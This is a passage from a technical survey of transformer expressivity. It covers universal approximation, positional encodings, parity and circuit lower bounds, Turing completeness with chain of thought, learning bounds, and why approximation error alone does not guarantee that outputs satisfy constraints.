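Abbasi and Hooshmand attribute the failure to translation invariance, meaning that the network receives only relative positions. But the proof relies on the attention weights adding up to 1. It holds for any matrix $B$, including one that encodes absolute positions, so it does not depend on translation invariance.

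Inputs of identical tokens have zero volume, so the argument rules out a small uniform error but not a small average error. Users can still enter such inputs as prompts by repeating one word. Luo and colleagues also found difficulties on ordinary inputs when they trained three-layer transformers to output each token's position in random sequences of 128 tokens, and to pick out the tokens at even positions. With T5's scheme, accuracy stayed below 60%.

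Their remedy multiplies each attention weight by a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose three identical tokens of value 1 attend to each other equally, and the multiplier is 0 for later tokens and 1 otherwise. The first, second and third tokens then get sums of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the sum shows each token's position. The modified transformer is universal in average error, and it reached 100% accuracy on both tasks. On WikiText-103, a standard test of language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) fell only slightly, from 24.0 to 23.2.

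In *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) found a sharper version of the obstruction. Their target is a clock, which outputs $i/n$ at position $i$ of a sequence of $n$ tokens. If the tokens are identical, a network that uses position only in its attention scores outputs the same number $b$ everywhere. Its errors at the first and last positions, $|b - 1/n|$ and $|b - 1|$, add up to at least $1 - 1/n$, so at least one of them is $(1 - 1/n)/2$ or more. For ten tokens this is 0.45. Over all lengths, the worst-case error is at least 1/2, which a network that always outputs 1/2 also achieves.

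The clock theorem holds even if the network has access to $n$, has different weights for each length and uses negative attention weights. It also holds for rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. It does not cover networks that receive a special start token, because the tokens are then no longer all identical. Many language models put such a token in front of every prompt, so this obstruction does not apply to them.

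### Contexts as probability distributions

All the universality theorems above fix the sequence length $n$ before choosing the network, but a chatbot uses the same weights for ten tokens and for a hundred thousand. *Transformers Are Universal In-Context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2025) removes this restriction by treating a context as a probability distribution over tokens, with probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ tokens. Attention computes an average over the context, so its formula makes sense for any distribution, even one with infinitely many tokens. Without masks or positions, the contexts $[a, b]$ and $[a, a, b, b]$ are the same distribution, so the network gives a token the same output in either one.

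The target function takes a distribution $\mu$ over tokens and a token $x$, returns a vector for $x$, and must be continuous in both inputs. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a little probability, or by moving probability a short distance. For any such target and tolerance, a single transformer approximates the target to within that tolerance for every distribution on a compact set of tokens and every $x$, regardless of the number of tokens. If tokens have $d$ numbers and outputs have $d'$, the network needs at most $d'$ heads per layer and vectors of $d + 3d'$ numbers for each token. The theorem doesn't limit the depth or the size of the feed-forward layers.

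The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. On a compact set, sums and products of a family of continuous functions can approximate every continuous function if the family includes a nonzero constant and, for any two points, a function that takes different values at them. For any two different contexts, some single attention head gives different outputs, but one layer cannot multiply the outputs of its heads, so the construction multiplies them in later layers.

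Continuity is a much stronger condition here than at a fixed length. Suppose a context contains one forbidden token $b$ and $n-1$ copies of a harmless token $a$. Replacing $b$ with $a$ moves only $1/n$ of the probability, so for large $n$ a continuous target must take nearly the same value with and without $b$. The theorem therefore does not cover a rule that outputs 1 if $b$ occurs anywhere and 0 otherwise. No single transformer of this kind can compute that rule at every length either, because its output is also continuous in the distribution.

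For causal masks, Furuya and colleagues give each token a time between 0 and 1, and require the context to change gradually over time.

### One causal transformer for every length

In their 2026 paper, Furuya and colleagues go further in the causal case. They treat a sequence of $n$ tokens as $n$ samples of a signal over a fixed period, with token $i$ at time $i/n$. A longer sequence is a finer recording of the same period, as when a weather station takes readings every minute instead of every hour.

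The inputs must share a common modulus of continuity. This is a continuous, nondecreasing and concave function $\omega$ with $\omega(0) = 0$, such that every permitted sequence $z$ of every length satisfies

$$\|z_j - z_i\| \leq \omega\!\left(\frac{|j - i|}{n}\right) \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

With $\omega(r) = r$, neighbouring tokens can differ by at most 0.01 in a sequence of 100 and by at most 0.0001 in a sequence of 10,000. The condition prevents longer sequences from oscillating ever faster, so sequences of all lengths can form one compact set together with the continuous signals they approach.

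The target is a family of functions, one for each sequence length $n$. Each function must be continuous and causal, and as $n$ grows the family must converge to a continuous operation on whole signals. For instance, the running total $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \leq i} z_j$ converges to an integral. For every such family and every $\varepsilon > 0$, a single transformer with one attention layer followed by one ReLU network has an error below $\varepsilon$ at every position of every permitted sequence, whatever its length. The transformer receives $i/n$ as an extra coordinate of the token at position $i$.

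The proof represents the first $i$ tokens as a distribution over pairs $(z_j, j/n)$, where $j/n$ is the time of token $j$. This preserves all the information, because the earliest time, $1/n$, gives the length $n$, and the times give the order of the tokens. The network can also compute the length. A head that weights all tokens equally computes the mean time, $(i+1)/(2n)$. Doubling this and subtracting $i/n$ gives $1/n$.

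Other heads project each pair onto some direction and take a softmax-weighted average of the projections, which is the Boltzmann operator again with an adjustable scale. Enough of these averages identify the distribution. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial in finitely many of these averages approximates the target, and the ReLU network approximates the polynomial. The construction doesn't require sharp attention, since with $i$ tokens in view, no weight has to exceed $e^{2\sqrt{2}}/i$, or about 1.7% for 1,000 tokens.

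The converse is also true. If transformers of this kind, of any depth, can approximate a family uniformly over all lengths, the family must converge to a continuous operation on signals. For example, the family that outputs 1 at every position when $n$ is even and −1 when $n$ is odd does not converge. It is easy to approximate at any single length, where it is constant. But on an input of zeros, the last output of a fixed transformer tends to a limit as $n$ grows, and every number is at least 1 away from either 1 or −1. The error over all lengths is therefore at least 1. A network that always outputs zero has an error of exactly 1, so no transformer of this kind does better.

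Text does not seem to meet the condition on inputs. Furuya and colleagues measured the largest difference between two vectors in a sequence as a function of their distance, and fitted a power law. In features that a pretrained time-series model computed from overlapping stretches of weather data, the exponent averaged 0.335, so doubling the distance increased the largest difference by 26%. For the input embeddings of BigBird, a language model, on seven sources of text, the exponents averaged between 0.011 and 0.013, an increase of less than 1%. Neighbouring words differ about as much as distant ones, and adding words to a text does not refine a signal. The measurements do not exclude some other representation of text that is regular enough. For ordinary embeddings, though, they give no reason to think that the theorem applies to a chatbot with ever longer prompts. (The paper also bounds the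 error of a network trained on sample sequences, which is a question about learning.)

### Approximation rates

For a Hölder target with exponent $\alpha$, the network of Jiao and colleagues has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ parameters. The upper bound of He and colleagues has the same power of $1/\varepsilon$, but Jiao and colleagues show that their result also holds for the uniform error. Raising $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1 halves the exponent, but smoothness beyond that may not help much. Abbasi and Hooshmand report that Nath and others found that, in the worst case, transformers must be excessively large even for smooth functions.

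A lower intrinsic dimension reduces the exponent itself. In *Learning Theory of Transformers*, Shi and Liao (2026) cover the set of possible inputs with small balls and store the target's value at each centre $c_i$. For an input $x$, the network averages the stored values with weights proportional to $\exp(-M\|x - c_i\|^2)$, where a large $M$ favours the nearest centres. The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for all centres and cancels, so ordinary softmax attention can compute these weights.

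The number of parameters depends on the number of balls. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, a network with two blocks and about $\varepsilon^{-k/\alpha}$ parameters achieves a uniform error of $\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For $\alpha = 1$ and inputs of 5,120 numbers on a ten-dimensional surface, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by about 1,000 instead of $2^{5120}$. The input is one vector, not a sequence of tokens, and the network's extra tokens store the centres of the balls. The error bound holds only for inputs on the surface, which excludes unusual inputs that lie off it.

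Structure in the target can also reduce the number of parameters needed, if the architecture matches it. Yu and colleagues studied one-layer transformers on targets that combine $D$ features, each the minimum of some function over many positions. With $D$ heads, the number of parameters needed grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that does not depend on the sequence length. With fewer heads and bounded weights, the exponent grows in proportion to the length. For two features, 1,000 positions and a single head of size 2, their lower bound on the number of parameters is of order $\varepsilon^{-61}$.

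A guarantee for all lengths is far more expensive. With $p$ parameters, tokens of $d$ numbers and a target of smoothness $\beta$, the bound of Furuya and colleagues on the uniform error is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log \log p}{\log p}\right)^{\beta/(d+2)}.$$

For $d = \beta = 1$, halving this bound requires increasing the network's size from a million parameters to about $10^{99}$. They also showed that for Hölder inputs, the worst-case error of any method that describes its approximation in $B$ bits falls only about as fast as a power of $1/\log B$. A better construction could improve the exponent, but no network with finite-precision weights can avoid this logarithmic dependence on the full class of targets.

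The main theorems compare as follows:

| Result | Architecture | What may grow | Error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Two heads of size 1 per block | Depth | Average | Fixed |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | One attention layer, rank-1 weights | Feed-forward width | Average | Fixed |
| Jiao and colleagues | Depth independent of tolerance | Feed-forward width | Uniform | Fixed |
| Luo and colleagues | Position only in softmax scores | Not universal at any size | Uniform | Fixed |
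| Luo and colleagues | Rescaled attention weights | Depth | Average | Fixed |
| Furuya and colleagues, 2025 | Unmasked, fixed number of heads | Depth, feed-forward layers | Uniform | Arbitrary |
| Furuya and colleagues, 2026 | Causal, one attention layer | Heads, feed-forward width | Uniform | Arbitrary, regular inputs only |
| Shi and Liao | Two blocks | Heads, storage tokens | Uniform | One input vector |

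## Approximating, computing and learning a function are different things

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For any fixed length $n$, some transformer gets the parity of every $n$-bit string right. There are only $2^n$ such strings, so some Hölder function takes the correct value at each of them, and the theorem of Jiao and colleagues guarantees a transformer that stays within 0.1 of that function everywhere. But Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers cannot model parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length.

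### One length and every length

The two results are compatible because universality allows a different network for each input length, as large as that length requires, whereas Hahn's result applies to a fixed network as its inputs get longer. Computing parity requires a single network that gives the right answer at every length. A short computer program can do this by reading the bits one at a time and flipping a switch at each 1.

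A one-layer network shows the difference. Let an attention head give all $n$ tokens equal weight, so that it returns the share of 1s, $x = k/n$. For $n = 4$, let the feed-forward layer compute

$$g(x) = 4x - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac14\right) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac34\right).$$

This function zigzags through the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at the shares 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so it gives the parity of a four-bit string. The same design works for $n$ bits with $n$ ReLU units and slopes of $n$. But the four-bit network fails on eight bits because a string with two 1s then has $x = 1/4$, and the network outputs 1 although the parity is 0.

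Furuya and colleagues' theorem for sequences of all lengths doesn't help either. It requires neighbouring tokens to become more alike as the sequence gets longer, which doesn't happen in the string 0101…

### Parity with a fixed network

Hahn's strongest result is about hard attention, where each head looks only at the token with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits, say 10%, so that they attract the attention of the first-layer heads. Each head then depends on only a few of the unfixed bits, however long the string is. Repeating this for every layer leaves a network whose output depends on at most $c$ unfixed bits, where $c$ does not grow with the string length $n$. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

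The same argument rules out deciding whether nested brackets match, which is part of checking whether a text is valid JSON. It does not apply to every property of the whole string. For example, a single hard-attention head can check that a string contains no 0s, because it only has to attend to a 0 if there is one.

With softmax attention, every token has some influence, but on long inputs the influence of each is small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no token's weight in an input of $n$ tokens exceeds $e^2/n$, which is 0.74% for 1,000 tokens. Hahn and Rofin (2024) state in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that, as a result, flipping one bit in the input to a transformer of any fixed depth without layer normalisation changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times $1/n$. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, so on long inputs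 a network that gives the correct answer a high probability on one string must give the wrong answer a high probability on the other. Hahn showed that the network's cross-entropy (the average of minus the log of the probability it gives to the right answer) therefore approaches the level of guessing as the strings get longer.

The network can still favour the correct answer by a tiny margin every time. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that does this for parity. It has perfect accuracy but poor cross-entropy. A program that always picks the more probable answer is always right, but one that samples at temperature 1 is wrong almost half the time on long strings. Layer normalisation can restore the confidence by dividing each vector by the spread of its entries, which magnifies small differences. The usual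 formula adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance, which limits the magnification, so Chiang and Cholak set it to zero. The resulting network computes parity with low cross-entropy, but transformers still do not learn parity well through training. They conclude that recognising a language, reaching low cross-entropy on it and learning it are three separate questions.

Their construction also needs the number $i/n$ at position $i$, which is unavailable when a model generates text from left to right, because the final length $n is not yet fixed. Later constructions removed this requirement but added others, such as hard attention or a positional encoding with no known limit on its growth. The construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) has none of these requirements. It uses four layers, ordinary softmax attention, no layer normalisation,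 and positional encodings that do not depend on the input length and grow only polynomially with position. It works with or without a causal mask.

They also proved that one layer is not enough to compute parity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For parity it is $n$, the maximum. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1s, it grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and is about 8 for strings of 100 bits. In a one-layer transformer, each token adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator of the softmax average. These terms depend only on the token's own bit, so each head outputs ratios of polynomials of degree 1. The final answer then depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree, and a theorem of Kane limits the average sensitivity of such a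 function to $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. One layer can compute majority at every length, but not parity, because parity's average sensitivity exceeds this limit for long strings.

A single attention layer needs more heads to compute the parity of longer strings. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), $k$ heads can compute the parity of at most $k$ bits, whatever the dimension or precision. The reason is easiest to see when the answer is the sign of a linear function of the heads' outputs (a linear readout). Multiplying out the $k$ softmax denominators turns this function into a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the bits, with the same sign. Averaging the polynomial over all reorderings of the string gives a polynomial in the number of 1s alone. For $k+1$ bits, it would have to change sign each time that number rises by one, which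 requires $k+1$ roots, more than its degree allows. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) replaces the linear function with a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) and shows that the number of heads times its degree must still grow at least in proportion to the string length $n$. For 1,000 bits, one layer with a linear readout needs 1,000 heads, while a suitable four-layer network of fixed size can compute parity at every length.

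### Circuit bounds

Circuit classes are a standard way to describe what a fixed number of parallel steps can compute. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns $n$ input bits into one output bit, and a circuit family has one circuit for each $n$. A problem is in the class $AC^0$ if some circuit family solves it using AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in $n$. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The class $TC^0$ also allows majority gates. Transformers resemble these circuits because they have a fixed number of layers, each processing all tokens at once.

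Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the resulting upper bounds, which depend on the type of attention and on how many bits the network uses for each number:

| Attention | Bits per number | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard (one position per head) | Any | $AC^0$ |
| Softmax, or an average over tied positions | Fixed | $AC^0$ |
| Softmax, or an average over tied positions | Proportional to $\log n$ | $TC^0$ |

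The proofs replace each operation in the transformer with a small circuit. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to pick out a single position, but averaging $n$ numbers requires majority gates.

Parity separates the two classes. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) quotes Håstad's theorem that a parity circuit of depth $D$ without majority gates needs at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/(D-1)})}$ gates, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor that depends on $D$. This grows faster than any polynomial, so parity is not in $AC^0$. Parity is easy to compute with majority gates, because one set of gates can test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two 1s and so on, and the parity is 1 if the largest count that passes is odd.

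The assumptions about precision matter in practice because a fixed number of bits makes equal attention impossible on long inputs. With eight binary places, a weight of 1/1,000 rounds to zero. Precision proportional to $\log n$ avoids this and is still modest, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. But being in $TC^0$ is a much weaker limitation than being in $AC^0$. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether $TC^0$ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The $TC^0$ bound alone therefore does not prove that any such problem is impossible for transformers.

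### Limits that remain with exact real numbers

Universal approximation theorems usually allow weights to be exact real numbers, which the circuit bounds exclude. Even with infinitely many digits available, a fixed transformer cannot store the answer to every question. Dooley, Yang and colleagues proved this in September 2026 in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. They showed that for a transformer of any fixed size with softmax attention, the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible pattern) is at most a constant times $n^4$ on inputs of length $n$.

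They applied this bound to symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts is

$$\binom{n+5}{5} \approx \frac{n^5}{120}.$$

With six symbols and inputs of length $n = 100$, there are about 97 million possible combinations of symbol counts. A symmetric function can assign yes or no to each combination independently, so the class of all symmetric functions has a VC dimension of order $n^5$. For large enough $n$ this exceeds the transformer's VC dimension, so there is some symmetric function that the transformer cannot compute with any weights. The argument fails with five symbols because the number of combinations then grows only like $n^4$.

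There is a single function that no transformer of fixed size can match at every input length, even if its weights change with the length. The combinations of depth, width and number of heads are countable, so each can be assigned its own length, chosen so that no transformer of that size can match some symmetric rule there. The function is defined to follow that rule at that length. Universality still holds at each length, because the network may be bigger there.

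The proof shows that such functions exist but does not identify one, and there may be no algorithm that computes them. Dooley and colleagues point out that real-valued transformers can also do things that no algorithm can. They constructed a transformer that decides exactly whether the share of 1s in a string is below Chaitin's $\Omega$, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No algorithm can generate the digits of $\Omega$. But a transformer can use only some of the digits it receives. If the first input is a real number, no fixed transformer can output its $b(n)$-th binary digit for every input length $n$ when $b(n)$ grows faster than $n^4$. These results assume exact arithmetic and do not cover networks that round.

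### Turing completeness

Everything so far is about a single pass through the network, but a language model runs in a loop, and each pass can use the text it has already written. Text that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought, or a scratchpad. The loop lets the number of steps grow with the problem.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. Neither Turing-completeness nor universal approximation implies the other. Cybenko's sums are universal approximators, but each has a fixed number of inputs and performs a fixed number of operations, so it cannot run a program of unlimited duration. For every $n$, some network correctly computes which programs of $n$ characters eventually halt, because there are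 finitely many such programs, but Turing proved that no single Turing machine can do this for all $n$.

A Turing-complete system need not be a universal approximator. For example, it may only accept or reject its input. If these answers count as 1 and 0, its output always differs by 1/2 from the constant function 1/2, which a universal approximator can match as closely as required. Turing completeness concerns exact answers on strings of every length, with no limit on the number of steps, whereas universal approximation concerns approximate values on a bounded domain.

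How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, log-precision softmax transformers stay inside $TC^0$ when the number of steps is proportional to $\log n$. With polynomially many steps, transformers that average over tied positions can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that a transformer of fixed size can be Turing complete with softmax attention. Earlier proofs for fixed-size transformers relied on hard attention. It is difficult to make softmax find one exact cell of a simulated tape, but easy to make it count, because a head with equal weights returns the share of tokens of each kind. The proof therefore simulates counter machines, which can compute anything a Turing machine can using only a few whole numbers,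 called counters, as memory. At each step, the machine tests which counters are zero and adds or subtracts fixed amounts.

The chain of thought is a list of the steps taken. To check whether a text contains an even number of a's, the transformer writes the token $\tau_0$, which stands for "subtract two", as long as the number of a's minus twice the number of $\tau_0$'s is positive. If the difference reaches zero, it writes $\tau_1$ and accepts. With four a's, the difference goes from 4 to 2 to 0. With three, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the transformer rejects the input. The transformer doesn't have to store the difference, because it can recompute it at every step from the text and the tokens written so far.

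Counting alone loses the order of the letters, and Jiang and colleagues proved that their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes, even with a chain of thought. To handle arbitrary inputs, they add a relative positional encoding. The transformer then writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the positions of a given letter. For an input of 20 letters this takes more than two million tokens, and each additional letter doubles that number. The construction also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the length and uses some feed-forward units whose output jumps from 0 to 1, a step that ReLU units can only approximate.

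Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, compared what such simulations require. To simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, Jiang and colleagues' construction needs a number of tokens exponential in $t$ and precision proportional to the time limit. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs only a number of tokens proportional to $t$ plus the length of the input, and they argue that a common 16-bit number format suffices for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. But its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so no single network of this kind can simulate a machine for an unlimited time.

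Precision also affects how long a scratchpad a model needs. Steifer considered a task in which the model reads a bit string and a position, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string. A transformer with fixed depth and precision, and width proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, needs a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some power of that length. Adding one recurrent layer, which updates a running state from left to right, removes the need for a scratchpad.

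Turing completeness implies that suitable weights exist for any program, including programs that break a given rule, so it does not make a model easier to control. Later work extends the result to prompting, where the prompt supplies the program. Turing completeness also makes some properties of these models undecidable.

### From existence to learning

None of the theorems above says that training finds the weights. Hahn and Rofin studied why training has such trouble with parity although suitable weights exist. They measured how much a network's output changes when its weights $\theta$ move a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

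$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\right)^2.$$

This quantity is the sharpness of the solution. A network in a flat region of weight space has low sharpness and keeps working when its weights change slightly.

For a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, they proved that on long inputs the sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, even as $\rho$ tends to zero. The bound assumes layer normalisation and a width well above the number of layers. For majority, the bound is about $\sqrt{n}/n$, which tends to zero. For parity, it is close to 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, midway between the two answers. However close the weights are to a perfect solution, the network fails on sufficiently long strings. This happens because a sensitive network relies on layer normalisation to magnify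 tiny differences, and a small change in the weights greatly changes the magnification.

Their experiments support this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per length, and discarded the runs that failed. The sharpness of the parity networks rose steadily with length. The networks for majority, the first bit and the mean had sharpness orders of magnitude lower, and it hardly rose with length. On parity with 25 bits, the training loss fell suddenly to zero as the sharpness jumped, which suggests that training had to find a narrow minimum in an otherwise flat loss landscape.

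The preference for insensitive functions also affects how transformers handle inputs that are missing from the training data. Hahn and Rofin generated random yes-or-no functions on strings of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. Across all the strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was larger when there were fewer training examples. If a rule's output often depends on a single token, a transformer may therefore learn a less sensitive version of it where examples are lacking. The preference can also help, because many real tasks are not very sensitive.

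A scratchpad removes the difficulty for parity. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one more bit. The sensitivity of each step stays bounded, so in the experiments the sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. The final answer is still the same function of the input, but training is much easier because the model learns to compute each entry from the last instead of computing the parity of the whole string at once.

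Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies only to very long inputs and to transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it. But it shows that a proof that a solution exists can be a poor guide to what training will find. Brösamle and Eckstein likewise note that transformers are hard to train on some tasks that their own constructions can solve. They trained small models to solve Sudokus by a standard search. Models that kept their context short by writing summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one long chain of thought failed beyond a certain length. Larger models did better on long contexts, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect.

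### Longer inputs than in training

Developers train models on texts of limited length, but users may enter longer ones. A model generalises in length if what it learned on short inputs also works on long ones. Hahn and Rofin's result explains why this fails for parity without a scratchpad. An error in the weights that is too small to matter at length 30 can make the output wrong at length 3,000.

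Other tasks go better. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers to carry out arithmetic with a chain of thought on inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested them on up to 300. When they wrote numbers in unary, so that 5 is aaaaa, accuracy stayed above 99% at every length. In binary, where the order of the digits matters, the model needed the relative positional encoding from their proof:

| Task, numbers in binary | Lengths 1–100 | Lengths 101–200 | Lengths 201–300 |
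|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, with the encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Primes, without it | 95% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Multiplication, with the encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication, without it | 64.4% | 0.02% | 0% |

The row for primes without the encoding shows why testing a model only on inputs like those it was trained on can be misleading. Accuracy was 95% on such inputs but collapsed at twice the length.

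Jiang and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a learner that is given the correct chain of thought for all inputs up to some length and picks a transformer that reproduces it, favouring simple ones. For every language that their counting programs can recognise, there is a training length beyond which the chosen transformer is correct on inputs of every length. The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and the learner is an idealisation that searches all transformers instead of following gradients.

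*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves a limit that applies even to ideal learners. If the chain of thought uses a fixed finite alphabet, transformers with guaranteed length generalisation can solve only problems in $TC^0$, so they lose the extra power that the chain of thought would otherwise provide. The two papers define the guarantee differently. Jiang and colleagues put no limit on the number of steps, whereas the *Barriers* theorem requires agreement up to a test length that depends on the training length.

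### How many examples learning takes

Even if test inputs resemble the training data, a learner needs enough examples. Dooley and colleagues derive from their VC bound that, for inputs of $n$ tokens, the gap between a transformer's error on $N$ training examples and its true error is at most about $n^2/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, this bound is uninformative unless there are more than $10^{12}$ examples.

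For networks with at most $p$ parameters trained on $N$ independent sequences, Furuya and colleagues bound the average squared error on a new sequence from the same source. The bound does not depend on sequence length, and it holds for the regular sequences and smooth targets of their 2026 approximation theorem. At a fixed confidence level and up to constants, it is the sum of three terms. The approximation term is the square of their earlier bound on the uniform error, and it falls as the network gets bigger. The estimation term, roughly $p\log(pN)/N$, is the error from fitting $p$ parameters to $N$ sequences. The optimisation term is the amount by which training misses the best possible fit to the data. They do not bound this term for gradient descent, so the theorem does not establish whether training finds a good network.

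If training does find the best fit, they set $p$ to about $\sqrt{N}$, and the root-mean-square error is then at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log\log N}{\log N}\right)^{\beta/(d+2)}.$$

For $\beta = d = 1$ the exponent is 1/3. Ignoring the constant, the expression is 0.575 for a million sequences and 0.493 for $10^{12}$, so a million times as much data reduces it by only about 14%. The reduction is this small because of the approximation term. With a million sequences, $p$ is 1,000, and without constants this term is about 0.43, compared with roughly 0.02 for the estimation term.

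This is an upper bound, so the actual error may fall much faster. It is an open question whether some targets in the class make every learner this slow. The bound applies only to the average error over sequences from the same source as the training data.

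## Why a small approximation error does not guarantee a property

Let $K$ be the set of outputs that obey some rule. It is tempting to argue from universal approximation to control as follows:

1. The desired behaviour is a function $f$ whose outputs all lie in $K$.
2. Transformers can approximate every such function as closely as desired.
3. Therefore some transformer's outputs all lie in $K$.
4. Therefore a developer can give this property to the transformer at hand.

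Approximating $f$ does not by itself guarantee that the outputs lie in $K$, but an extra condition can. Even if a suitable transformer exists, it may be much larger than the developer's, and training may not find its weights, as can happen with the parity function.

There may also be no continuous function that has the desired property. For example, no continuous function can jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. This problem does not arise for text prompts of a fixed length.

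### From near the set to inside it

If a network's uniform error is at most $\varepsilon$, each output is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $K$, but it can still be outside $K$. For example, let $K$ be the numbers with absolute value at most 0.1, and let the target be 0.1 for every input. A network that always outputs 0.1001 has a uniform error of 0.0001, yet all its outputs are outside $K$. Kratsios and colleagues make the same point about the classical theorems, and note that under banking regulations a breach of any size incurs a large fine. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) also observe that universal approximation theorems do not guarantee constraint satisfaction, and they add a network layer that does guarantee it.

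The other remedy is to leave a margin. If the network is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input $x$, and every point within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ lies in $K$, then all the network's outputs lie in $K$. In the example, a target of 0.09 and a tolerance of 0.01 give outputs between 0.08 and 0.1.

When $K$ is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and has an interior, any bounded target can be given such a margin. Suppose $K$ contains a ball of radius $r$ around a point $c$. Replace $f$ with

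$$f_t(x) = (1-t)\,f(x) + t\,c, \qquad 0 < t < 1.$$

Every point within $tr$ of $f_t(x)$ lies in $K$, so a network that approximates $f_t$ with a uniform error of at most $tr$ satisfies the rule exactly. Making $t$ small keeps $f_t$ close to $f$. For such sets, an approximation theorem that bounds the uniform error therefore implies that a network satisfying the rule exists.

Other sets do not allow a margin. Every probability vector has vectors arbitrarily close to it whose entries do not add up to 1. The same problem arises for whole numbers and for any rule that requires an exact equality. In these cases, the architecture has to ensure that the output lies in $K$, as a softmax layer does for probabilities.

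Control engineers use margins in this way. A model predictive controller measures the state of a machine, computes the best sequence of actions over the next few steps within given limits, applies the first action and starts again. This takes a lot of computation, so engineers train neural networks to imitate the controller. A lemma in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) gives the margin condition for this case: if the original controller tolerates errors up to $\varepsilon$ and the network is always within $\varepsilon$ of it, the network's planned actions are admissible.

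Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, choose $\varepsilon$ first and then design the original controller for tighter limits. Its actions must stay at least $\varepsilon$ inside their limits. The machine's predicted state needs a margin that grows with the number of steps $n$, because each error affects all later states:

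$$\frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\, L_u\, \varepsilon.$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_u$ bound how strongly the next state responds to a change in the current state and in the action. With $L_x = 1.2$, $L_u = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 0.01 after one step, 0.26 after ten and 1.87 after twenty. If the limits are narrower than the margin, no plan can stay that far inside them. A method for power grids in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) therefore first calculates how far it can tighten the limits. It then finds a network size for which some network's worst-case violation of the tightened limits is smaller than the amount of tightening.

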